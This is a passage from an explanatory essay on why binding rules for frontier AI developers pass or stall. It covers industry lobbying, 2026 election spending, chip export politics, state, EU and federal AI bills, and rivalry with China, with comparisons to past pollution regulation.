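| Limits that raise prices or keep new models off the market | Developers and more than a billion users | The same wide public | Majoritarian, with organised opposition from developers |
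| Subsidies, liability protection or exemption from state laws | Taxpayers and people whom AI harms | A few developers | Client |
| Limits on chip exports | Chip makers | The public, and companies that compete with the foreign buyers | Entrepreneurial, with some interest-group politics |

In a hypothetical market, five developers share a billion users and face a bill requiring audits that would cost each company $60 million in total. A campaign to defeat the bill would cost $100 million. No company would pay for the campaign alone, but all five could gain by splitting its cost. If the companies passed the full cost of the audits on to users, each user would pay 30 cents.

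A second bill would delay every new model by three months. If each company expected to earn $20 billion a year from its next model, the delay would cost it $5 billion. Any one of them could then pay for the campaign alone and save fifty times what it spent. The second bill therefore gives the same number of companies a far stronger reason to fight.

A legislature can more easily write a rule with few opponents when there are few AI developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a bill that covers mainly the developers of powerful models and leaves out most of the businesses that use them. Banks, hospitals and shops that use AI then have less reason to object. Congress did something similar in 1990 when it left most factories and small boilers out of the acid rain programme.

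A limit that took AI away from its users would be much harder to pass. Barnett thinks the influence of AI companies is an obstacle to restraint that can be reversed, but that public dependence on AI would be hard to reverse. His proposal would therefore let people keep using existing models while governments stopped the training of more dangerous ones. Similarly, people could keep using their refrigerators when governments limited CFC production.

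Exemptions for the industry are client politics, so they look like the easiest measures to pass. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published documentation about their models (Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*). The House also voted that year to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

The Senate removed the House's provision by 99 votes to 1. This time both sides were organised. The provision's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, child safety groups and musicians, some of whom already had laws to defend.

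### What would the pollution cases lead us to expect?

Du Pont accepted a CFC phaseout partly because it could sell the replacement. AI developers have no equivalent yet. A company could sell a more carefully tested model, but testing can't currently show that a very capable model is safe, and customers may not pay more for the extra testing. If a law stopped the release of stronger models, companies could keep selling their current ones, though they would compete with free open-weight models that are only months behind.

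The companies also differ in how much they could lose from regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI, so they are more like an oil company than Du Pont. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, but they are spending so much on data centres that a long pause would hurt them too. Audits would not threaten any of these companies. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development does, since only a few companies train frontier models, and only once or twice a year.

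Users would barely notice the effects of audits. Everyone who relied on a popular model would notice if it were withdrawn. A delayed release would fall somewhere in between, because people rarely miss a product they have never tried.

Some AI companies would gain from rules that burden their rivals. Developers that sell access to their models would benefit from limits on open weights, and American developers benefit when China cannot buy chips. This gives the industry reasons to split over regulation, as the CFC makers and cigarette companies did.

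### Do large developers want rules that protect them?

Critics suspect that the leading companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

Fixed compliance costs favor large companies over small ones. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.025% of revenue from a company that earns $40 billion and 10% from one that earns $100 million. Critics of the 2009 tobacco law similarly complained that it favored Philip Morris.

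Defenders of AI regulation reply that most of the laws exempt small companies. The main duties in California's law, for example, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Big developers have also often opposed binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all argued against a strict California bill in 2024, and OpenAI's president has been one of the largest donors to a political network that wants light regulation. Companies would be unlikely to pay to stop strict rules if they expected those rules to protect them.

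This reply is a better answer to the charge that large companies want strict regulation than to the charge that they want a rule that suits them. A mild national law that replaced fifty sets of state laws could be worth a lot to a large developer. Anthropic supports stronger safeguards that it would also have to follow, but it may expect to comply more easily than its rivals. Its motives are hard to establish from outside, and the ozone treaty reduced CFCs whatever Du Pont's motives were.

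The contents of a rule can show whether it favours particular companies. The EPA allocated CFC quotas by past production, which directly rewarded established companies. A permit system that allocated compute by past use would do the same in AI. Requiring official approval before each release also gives a government more room to favour particular companies than requiring every company to publish a safety plan. A company that had published a model's weights could not comply with a duty to withdraw dangerous models, so that duty could act as a ban on open-weight models. Such a ban might be justified if the models were dangerous enough, but it would also help the companies that sell access to their models.

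### Which binding laws have passed?

In September 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

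Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill the year before. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. He objected partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The bill covered few companies, which made it easy to administer but also gave Newsom a reason to reject it.

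New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. The legislature first passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on changes that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. By June 2026, three states had laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

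The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Some of the opposition came from outside the biggest companies. France, Germany and Italy tried in late 2023 to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation, and the small French developer Mistral lobbied for weaker rules.

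These laws are the best evidence that binding rules on a few AI companies can pass. California acted less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, far sooner than governments acted on lead or sulphur dioxide. But requiring companies to publish a safety plan is much closer to requiring a warning on a cigarette packet than to capping CFC production. The companies already published similar plans, so the California law required little change from them.

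### What did $79 million buy in the 2026 elections?

AI companies and their investors have organised quickly, as Olson would expect. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $20 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2025.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

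The AI industry funded groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

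More than a quarter of the $79 million went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, also favoured regulation and had campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of how voters judged the issue.

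Both networks then became cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. The competitive race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

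*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from cryptocurrency. Their candidates won the races they were already expected to win, but most of the money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

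Campaign spending may influence Congress even when it fails to win the election. A member who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, and Leading the Future has just over $20 million left. Private lobbying on the details of a bill may also work better than television advertisements, because voters hardly notice it.

Opposition to data centres had a clearer effect. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) lists anger at data centres as one of the reasons Democrats won control of Congress. Each data centre is in a particular place, and people who live nearby worry about noise and electricity bills. They can vote against it without forming a lobby. Resources cites an estimate that local opposition had already stopped or delayed $156 billion of projects.

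This anger may not lead to safety rules for frontier developers. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and 27% about AI escaping human control. Wilson's policy entrepreneur could try to link the two concerns, but Congress could also help displaced workers or limit electricity prices without regulating the models.

### How much influence do chip makers have?

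Nvidia has enough at stake to lobby alone. If looser export controls would bring chip makers $10 billion a year and Nvidia kept its 86% share of the market, it would gain $8.6 billion a year. By Olson's formula, it should be willing to pay for the whole lobbying campaign.

Nvidia had several successes in 2025, including one over the H20, a chip it had designed for China under earlier export rules. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chip in April, but the administration agreed to allow sales again in July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Huang argued that the restrictions would push Chinese customers towards Huawei.

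Congress then considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported it because it would have put their orders ahead of those from Chinese buyers. Anthropic, which does not sell to Chinese companies, also wanted tighter controls. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of the annual defence law that December. That same month, Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China.

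Nvidia was not the only influence on the administration, which was also negotiating with China over trade and rare minerals and wanted a share of the revenue. Nvidia has not always won. The November 2026 rule on remote access went against its interest in selling to data centres that serve Chinese customers. Still, this record fits the view that one dominant company can be a formidable opponent, even when other very large companies are on the other side.

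### Forcing a company to act without a new law

In June 2026 the US government showed how easily it could restrict a frontier developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article about these events, argues that the country now has a licensing system in practice. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

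This is the strongest evidence so far for the administrative claim. Officials had to deal with only one company to take two models away from all its customers. They could not have done this with open-weight models.

The department used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, so the episode does not show that binding law is easy to pass. Officials can reverse such an order as quickly as they issue it, and companies cannot look up the standard they have to meet. Lead additive makers, by contrast, knew which law EPA was applying and could challenge its evidence in court.

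The White House took a gentler approach in September. On the 29th, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The December meeting added these dates, according to The Jerusalem Post:

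- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will set up controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review whether they are keeping to the accord.

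Six companies agreed to these dates 65 days after the signing, which would have been very hard to arrange with six thousand. But a company that misses a deadline faces no stated fine, and each will hire its own auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may be slow to criticise it. The history of Ethyl's research on lead shows the risk of relying on a company's own experts.

A government agency could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. The agency would need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release. Having few companies reduces the number of inspections, but each inspection is far harder than reading the sulphur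 monitor on a chimney.

### Why has Congress not passed a law?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable change in Washington afterwards, particularly among officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI and tried to block state safety laws. Mythos may have made an abstract danger easier to picture, as the ozone hole did with CFCs.

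Several bills followed.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | Rules for frontier developers and a voluntary testing programme | Would override state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent audits, safety plans and transparency reports | Would override some state safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Would leave stronger state laws in place |
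| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Would leave stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Would leave stronger state laws in place |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first two proposals together. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls their draft the most serious bipartisan effort yet. The newsletter Transformer compared the other three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) and reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law.

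Much of the early dispute was about *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft would preempt state laws on model development, which single out the largest developers, for three years. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the harm from its preemption would outweigh the good in the rest. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

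Preemption made an entrepreneurial bill partly a client one, because the companies would have accepted a federal duty in exchange for relief from state laws. None of the three proposals that Transformer compared in December would preempt stronger state laws. The elections may have weakened the case for such a trade, though the sponsors may also have been responding to their critics.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but by September none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, a Republican wanted a "kill switch" for AI and Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, but neither plan had a date for a vote (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to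 reintroduce it.

Company lobbying is only one possible cause of the delay. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and the two parties disagree about state powers. The new task force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" within the administration, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Three years is short compared with the ten Congress took to act on acid rain. The evidence so far counts against the claim that binding federal rules are easy to pass when they apply to only a few companies, but it is too early to say that concentration has made them harder.

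### Why does rivalry with China matter?

One of the strongest arguments against regulating AI companies is that China might take the lead while American developers slowed down, and a count of companies doesn't take this into account.

The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. AI could be different, as an invented example shows. Two countries are developing dangerous AI, and each can lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if it slows down. Slowing down costs a country $300 billion, and each percentage point is worth $200 billion to each country. A country that slows down alone loses $100 billion. If both slow down, each gets $400 billion in benefits and comes out $100 billion ahead. But each would do better still if only the other slowed down, since it would get $200 billion in benefits at no cost.

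Two governments are a very small group, so they should be able to bargain and notice much of each other's cheating. The difficulty is getting them to trust each other. Barnett expects countries to accept long-term limits only if they can check that their rivals are following them, which could mean letting foreign inspectors into secret data centres. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He also warns that an agreement would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI, even if the number of companies stayed the same.

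Rivalry with China does not always work against regulation. At a House committee hearing on competition with China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it's safe" (Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*). Fear of foreign hackers and armies can also win over politicians who normally oppose new rules on business, and the government has used export controls on both chips and models. However, *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that talk of a race suits American companies that would rather avoid strict rules at home.

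Belfield proposes using the concentrated chip supply to bring other countries into an agreement. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. The plan would work best on countries that have no other source of chips. Each sale of advanced chips to a country outside the agreement would weaken its reason to join.
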